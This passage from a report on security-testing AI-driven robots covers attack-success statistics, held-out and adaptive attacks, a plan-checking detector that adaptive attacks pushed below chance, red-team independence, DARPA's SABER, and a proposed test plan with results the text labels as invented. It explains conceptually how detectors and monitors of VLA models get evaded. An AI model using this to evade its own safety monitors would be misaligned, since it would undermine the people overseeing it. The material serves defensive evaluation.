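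| Condition | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both cameras working | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| Scene camera black | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5 of 10 | 24–76% |

Even a robot that fails more than a quarter of the time could plausibly get the perfect score. If a black picture and a frozen one were equally harmful, a gap at least as large as the one observed would still turn up about 14% of the time by Fisher's exact test. The real-robot trials alone therefore don't establish that the two faults differ, and the evidence for a difference comes mainly from the hundreds of simulated attempts. The harm figures are even less precise. The arm touched something it shouldn't have in two of the nine successful runs with a black scene picture, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 55%.

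Small samples also affect the worst-component score. If the 5% came from one blocked attack in 20, the interval would run from about 1% to 24%. That is wide, but its upper end is far below the 60% for the camera, so more testing would probably leave the two in the same order.

Few laboratories can run thousands of trials on a real robot, especially when the robot may hit something. Liu and colleagues suggest large simulated tests first, then tests with realistic sensor effects, and finally tests on a real robot at low speed and force, with soft targets and an independent emergency stop. The statistics come from simulation, and the real trials can show whether the simulator left out something important.

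### When no attack succeeds

A defence that blocks every attack in a test still has an unknown failure rate. If each attack has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If all n attacks in a test fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 3/n. The 3 approximates −ln(0.05). All 35 jailbreaks failed against RoboGuard on a real robot, which supports an upper limit of about 3/35, or 9%. Supporting a limit of 1% takes about 300 attacks with no successes, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

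The limit holds only if the attacks are independent, each has the same chance of success, and they are a fair sample of the attacks the claim covers. Those 35 attempts were different wordings of seven harmful behaviours, so they probably counted for fewer than 35 independent attempts. Testers also have to fix n in advance and leave the defence unchanged during the test. If they patch it after each successful attack and restart the count, the final run of failed attacks makes the defence look better than it should.

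The rule fails altogether when attackers learn between attempts. Suppose a thief tries the codes of a three-digit lock in order, starting at 000. After 300 failures, the formula gives an upper limit of 1% per attempt, and the thief's chance on the next attempt is indeed only 1 in 700. But each failure rules out a code, so the thief is certain to have the right one by the thousandth attempt and can open the lock every time after that. The 300 failures were therefore not evidence that the lock would keep most attempts out.

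Someone attacking a robot can learn much faster than that, because a blocked command may reveal which rule blocked it. A long run of failed attacks is better evidence that a defence will stop such an attacker if the testers also describe how much time and access they had, what they knew about the design and whether they could see why each attempt failed. The red team spent six weeks on the rebuilt Little Bird helicopter with access to its source code, and failed to break in. That failure doesn't yield a percentage, but it is more convincing than 300 blocked attacks from a fixed list.

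## Held-out attacks and independent red teams

The result of a security test depends on which attacks the testers tried. Amorim and colleagues, for example, tested their drone monitor only on the three attacks they had written its rules for. A more realistic test uses held-out attacks, which nobody used to design, train or tune the defence.

### Four degrees of holding out

Suppose the warehouse robot's designers trained its detector on 1,000 printed patches, all in view of the scene camera. Testers could make the next attack differ from the training attacks in four ways.

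| What is new | Example | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instance | A patch with another pattern | The detector hasn't just memorised its training patches | Every other kind of attack |
| The attack family | A replayed picture | The defence works beyond patches | Families nobody has thought of |
| The target component | False lidar scans | The defence also works when another part is compromised | Several compromised parts at once |
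| The attacker | An outside team chooses | The result doesn't depend on the designers' imagination | Whether a better team would have succeeded |

New instances are easy to produce because a program can generate thousands of patterns, but a detector that passes a test on them may have learned only what patches look like.

Holding out a whole family of attacks is more informative, but the result depends on where testers draw the line between families. For example, π0.5 learned to cope with black pictures from either camera but still usually failed with frozen ones. Testers who grouped both faults as "camera failure" would have missed this difference. A sensible rule is to separate two attacks whenever a defence could stop one by a method that has no effect on the other.

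Attacking a new component tests whether the designers have correctly identified the trusted base, meaning the components the defence relies on. If a detector compares the camera picture with the joint angles, false joint readings should defeat it, and a test that confirms this adds little. Attacks on components that the designers believe the defence doesn't need are more useful, because they can reveal a dependency the designers missed.

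An outside attacker may try things the designers never considered, unlike Boeing when it attacked its own geofence on the Little Bird helicopter.

Once the designers have seen the result of a held-out attack and repaired the defence, they have prepared for that attack, so the next test needs a new one.

### A detector that attackers learned to avoid

Holding out an attack limits what the defence's designers know about it. An attacker designs an adaptive attack to defeat a particular defence, so the attack depends on what the attacker knows about that defence. A defence can pass a test with held-out attacks and fail one with adaptive attacks, or the reverse.

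*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) evaluates a detector for vision-language-action (VLA) models that write a short plan before they move. The detector checks whether the plan fits the instruction, for example whether it names the right object. Its score is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen attacked case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

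| Attack | Adapted to the detector? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Plan names the wrong object | No | 0.996 |
| Plan fully garbled | No | 0.999 |
| Plan's words shuffled | No | 0.498 |
| Camera picture altered | No | 0.463–0.692 |
| Wrong object, partly adapted | Yes | 0.493 |
| Wrong object, fully adapted | Yes | 0.259 |

If designers had built this detector to catch wrong objects and tested it on garbled plans as the held-out attack, they would have reported an excellent result. When the attacker took the detector into account, the detector did no better than guessing, and then much worse. In simulated robot runs, the partly adapted attack lowered task success by about 8 percentage points, as much as the original attack. The detector's flag rate fell from 98.9% under the original attack to 5.5% under the partly adapted one, slightly below its 6.3% false-alarm rate on clean runs.

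An AUC of 0.259 means the detector usually rated attacked plans as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC to 0.741 against this attack but lower it to 0.004 against the original attack, which the attacker could then use again.

The choice of held-out attack also mattered, because designers who held out shuffled plans or altered pictures would have found the weakness without any adaptation. Trinh and colleagues say the detector did poorly on altered pictures because a false picture shifts the plan and the movements together, so the two remain consistent. They tested only in simulation and present the result as a limit of this type of detector, not as proof that every consistency check must fail.

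The same experiments show how a careless comparison can make a defence look good. Adding a check on unusual movements appeared to raise task success under attack by 24.6 percentage points over the plan check alone. But the plan check was set so strictly that it stopped 40–67% of runs without an attack. When both versions were tuned to stop about 8% of those runs, the robot completed 42.2% of attacked tasks with the combined check, 48.8% with the plan check alone and 49.8% with neither. Since these checks could only stop the robot, they could not raise task success above the undefended rate. A fair test would also have counted how many of the stopped runs were about to cause harm.

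The joint check from Wang and colleagues held up better against two adaptive attacks, but its designers ran those attacks themselves. People who attack their own defence have little reason to keep trying after an attack fails, which is the main argument for using an independent red team.

### Who controls the red team

A red team is a group of testers who play the attacker. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) cites a definition from NIST, which requires the group to have authorisation and to aim at improving security. A manufacturer's own staff could meet that definition. How independent a team is depends on five further questions:

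- Who pays? A team that hopes for another contract from the manufacturer has a reason to go easy.
- Who picks the targets? A manufacturer that does can leave out the state estimate.
- Who sees the design? Without it, testers may spend weeks working out what the designers already know.
- Who may publish? If the manufacturer can veto the report, buyers will see only the good results.
- Who decides when testing ends? A manufacturer could stop while the defence still has a clean record.

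A red team can be independent even if the manufacturer pays it. Fixing the fee in advance and writing the right to publish into the contract removes much of the pressure to please the manufacturer. Giving the manufacturer a veto over publication is worse than taking its money, because even skilled and honest testing can't make up for a veto.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes a programme in which contractors build attack tools, a government team uses them, and other research groups supply the vehicles and drones. The attackers therefore don't answer to the people whose machines they attack, but the government team also plans the exercises and evaluates the results. Some of the work is classified, so the public may never see the most serious failures.

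SABER scores the attackers as follows:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ₁ × P + θ₂ × T + θ₃ × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the θ values are weights. The programme aims to raise this score by 40% over nine months.

Rewarding testers for successful attacks is a good incentive, but the score can rise without the attacks doing any more damage. Suppose the three weights are equal, P is 0.6, and T and C are both 0.9. The score is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If the team cuts T and C to 0.6, the score rises by a third to 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67, although the vehicle's performance hasn't changed. The ground-vehicle exercise measures performance by average speed, so a vehicle that detects an attack and slows down to stay safe would earn the attackers as much credit as one that slows down because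 it is lost.

### Black box, full design or a foothold

The results also depend on where the testers start. With black-box access, they can use only the robot's ordinary inputs and outputs. With full design access, they also have the documents and source code. With a granted foothold, they start with control of one component, as the helicopter's red team did in its camera partition. The difference is easiest to see by splitting the risk in two:

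chance of harm = chance of getting in × chance of harm once in

A black-box test measures the chance that an attacker gets in multiplied by the effect of the compromise. A test in which the red team can see the design measures the same product for a better-informed attacker. If the red team starts with a foothold, the chance of getting in is 1, so the test measures only the effect. Graceful degradation is about what a robot does after a compromise, so only tests that start with a foothold measure it directly.

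Suppose attackers get into robot A 1% of the time and always cause harm once inside, while they get into robot B 10% of the time and then cause harm in one case out of ten. A black-box test would show a 1% risk of harm for both robots. If someone then publishes a flaw that makes entry certain, robot A's risk rises to 100% and robot B's to 10%.

Black-box tests also provide very little data on containment. In 100 attempts on robot A, testers would expect to get in only once. If they started each attempt from a foothold, they would have 100 observations of what happens after a break-in. Testers with a foothold still benefit from design access, because it helps them find the most damaging use of the component they control.

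### Is a foothold too generous?

Real attackers don't start with access to the robot's internal systems. DARPA criticises earlier research on attacking AI on similar grounds, because it often assumed full access to the model and perfect control over its inputs. DARPA regards those results as an upper bound on what an attacker could do in practice, so SABER's testers get no passwords, model weights or pre-installed back doors.

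That is the right choice for estimating how much danger a deployed vehicle is in. An unrealistic foothold could also lead designers to spend their budget on a compromise that nobody could achieve and leave an easier one unfixed. A foothold in a place that favours the defender can make a defence look stronger than it is. DARPA describes the camera system where it placed the helicopter's attackers as non-critical, so their failure to spread from there is weaker evidence about a compromised flight computer.

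A foothold test measures containment, not the difficulty of entry. Measuring containment separately is useful because the two can change independently. For example, *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, explains that since Unitree fixed its cloud service, a Bluetooth attacker targeting the G1 humanoid needs either the owner's account or a key obtained earlier. The fix made entry harder but left containment unchanged.

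The objection still limits how people should use the result. A 35% failure rate measured after testers are given a foothold leaves out how likely an attacker is to gain one, so it is not the chance that someone will hack the robot. Testers should also state exactly what access they were given, because "control of the scene camera" could mean choosing every picture or only delaying them.

### Red teaming robot models automatically

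Human red teams are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate part of the work. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, searched for ordinary instructions that a robot should be able to follow but can't. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene and the name of a task, and writes several sets of instructions for it.
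2. The program keeps the most varied of five sets.
3. A simulated robot tries to follow each instruction.
4. Instructions that made the robot fail go back to GPT-4o as examples for the next round.

OpenVLA picked up a Coke can in 76.0% of attempts with the benchmark's own instruction and 30.8% with the new ones, even without the feedback in step 4. The success rate of 3D-Diffuser, a smaller model, fell from 90% to 53% on one set of tasks and from 79% to 3% on another. Instructions that made 3D-Diffuser fail often made a different model fail too. The robots also knocked objects off the table when instructed to move things gently.

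Some of these failures may be due to bad instructions. For a task named "push into drawer", one generated instruction was only to find the drawer and open it fully. The 76.0% also comes from just 25 starting positions, though the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict failures without running the robot in each new condition. They took ordinary camera pictures and used an image generator to change the lighting or the table, or to add an object or a person. They then measured how far each edited picture was from normal ones in the robot model's own internal features, and flagged those beyond a threshold:

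predicted success = 1 − share of edited pictures flagged

The researchers set the threshold so that the formula gave the correct success rate for normal conditions, about 65%. They then tested its predictions in more than 500 trials on a real robot arm, covering two models and 12 changes. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one model and 19 for the other. An error of 19 points is large, but similar to the uncertainty from running 20 trials per condition.

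The method was better at finding which changes mattered. It correctly predicted that changing the table height would lower one model's success rate far more than having a person stand nearby. The real success rate fell from about 65% to 10% when the table height changed by a few centimetres, and stayed about the same with the person there. Training on roughly an hour of extra data for each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance then raised success in those conditions two- to sevenfold.

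Neither study tested a defence or involved a malicious attacker. Karnik and colleagues' search could fairly easily be adapted to test a plan verifier, by looking for requests that lead to dangerous plans the verifier approves. Majumdar and colleagues' method would be less reliable against an attack, because it assumes that harmful pictures look unusual to the model, and an attacker can look for one that doesn't. The method also misses changes that the camera can't detect, such as a heavier object.

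### Outside tests of real robots

The G1 attack is the clearest recent case of an outsider testing a physical robot. Olivier Laflamme published the findings himself, and Хакер reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots. He was looking for ways in, so the findings don't show how often any defence contained an attack.

Competitions have also begun to cover robots. VicOne organised a contest for the DEF CON 34 hacker convention with tasks that included misleading a robot's AI model, tampering with that model and exploiting weak connections between programs. Each team attacked its own simulated copy of a small robot. Simulation keeps people safe and makes the tasks repeatable, but it can't show how a real motor or camera would respond. The contest was also limited to scenarios that VicOne chose.

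SABER should eventually provide field tests. In May 2026, the software company Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that includes them (Kitware, 2026). No public results had been found by early December. The programme concentrates on AI that interprets data rather than AI that generates outputs, so VLA models probably fall outside its main scope. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers have focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data and links around it.

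The joint check, the frozen-picture detector in *ActFovea* and the AEGIS filter are VLA defences with results from their own designers, but there is no known independent test of any of them on a physical robot, which is a serious gap. *RedPhys* (2026) tested 12 attacks and 3 defences on 13 models, using a common black-box platform. The defences process the input before the model receives it, and none gave general protection. But the models were vision-language models and agents that use software tools, so the result may not apply to models that move an arm directly. Two surveys quoted earlier, by Li and colleagues on VLA safety and by Liu and colleagues on robots that use foundation models, list common evaluation standards as an open problem.

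### A test plan for the warehouse robot

An independent test of the warehouse robot could go as follows.

Before anyone attacks, the designers and testers write down the safety properties that must hold. For example, the base must stay at least half a metre from people, the gripper must never exceed a set force, and the robot must reach its minimum-risk condition within a stated time. Losing a required protection, such as the action filter, also counts as a violation. They then freeze the hardware and software, and any later repair starts a new test.

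The testers compromise the robot's nine components one at a time, with written limits on what they control. They also test pairs of components. Testing all 36 possible pairs would take too long, so they pick pairs that share a computer, a network or a data source, since one break-in could plausibly give an attacker both.

The test should include one family of attacks held out from the designers. For the scene camera, the families might be printed patches, replayed pictures, misleading text and films on the lens. The designers may prepare for three of them. The testers choose the fourth in secret and leave a dated copy of their choice with a third party to show that they made it before seeing the defence.

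The testers then receive the full design and a working copy of the defence so that they can adapt their attacks. They might have six weeks, as the helicopter's red team did, and they should learn why each attempt failed. Results from before and after this stage should be reported in separate columns, because a single average would hide a collapse like the plan detector's.

A simulator is a good place to start. Testing nine parts against three groups of attacks (prepared, held-out and adapted), with 300 runs for each combination, takes 8,100 runs. At a minute each, one computer could finish them in under six days. Doing 300 runs per combination also lets testers draw useful conclusions about attacks that never succeed.

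The testers then move from the simulator to a caged robot. They repeat the most successful attack on each part 30 times, using reduced force, a separate emergency stop, and dummies in place of people. At five minutes a run, this takes about 23 hours. They should also repeat some attacks that failed in the simulator, since it may have left out conditions those attacks needed to work.

Here are invented results for three of the parts. Each figure is the share of runs with a safety violation, and the last two columns both use the most successful attack the testers found.

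| Part compromised | Prepared attacks | Held-out family | Best adapted attack | Same attack, caged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera | 1% | 12% | 35% | 11 of 30 |
| Lidar | 0% | 2% | 4% | 1 of 30 |
| VLA model | 0% | 1% | 3% | 8 of 30 |

The camera defence works mainly against attacks its designers prepared for, and it needs a redesign more than it needs extra training data. The lidar defence holds up in every test. In the VLA row, the simulator predicted a violation in 3% of runs, but the real robot had one in 27%. One possible cause is that the arm brakes more slowly than the simulator assumed. Until the testers find the cause, none of the simulated results for the arm can be trusted.

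Testers should publish a report of every successful attack, including the software version, the access they had and the time they spent. They can withhold the instructions for repeating an attack for a fixed period, say 90 days, to give the manufacturer time to repair the flaw. They should publish the failure rates immediately, so that a warehouse owner can slow the robots down or keep people out of their aisles.
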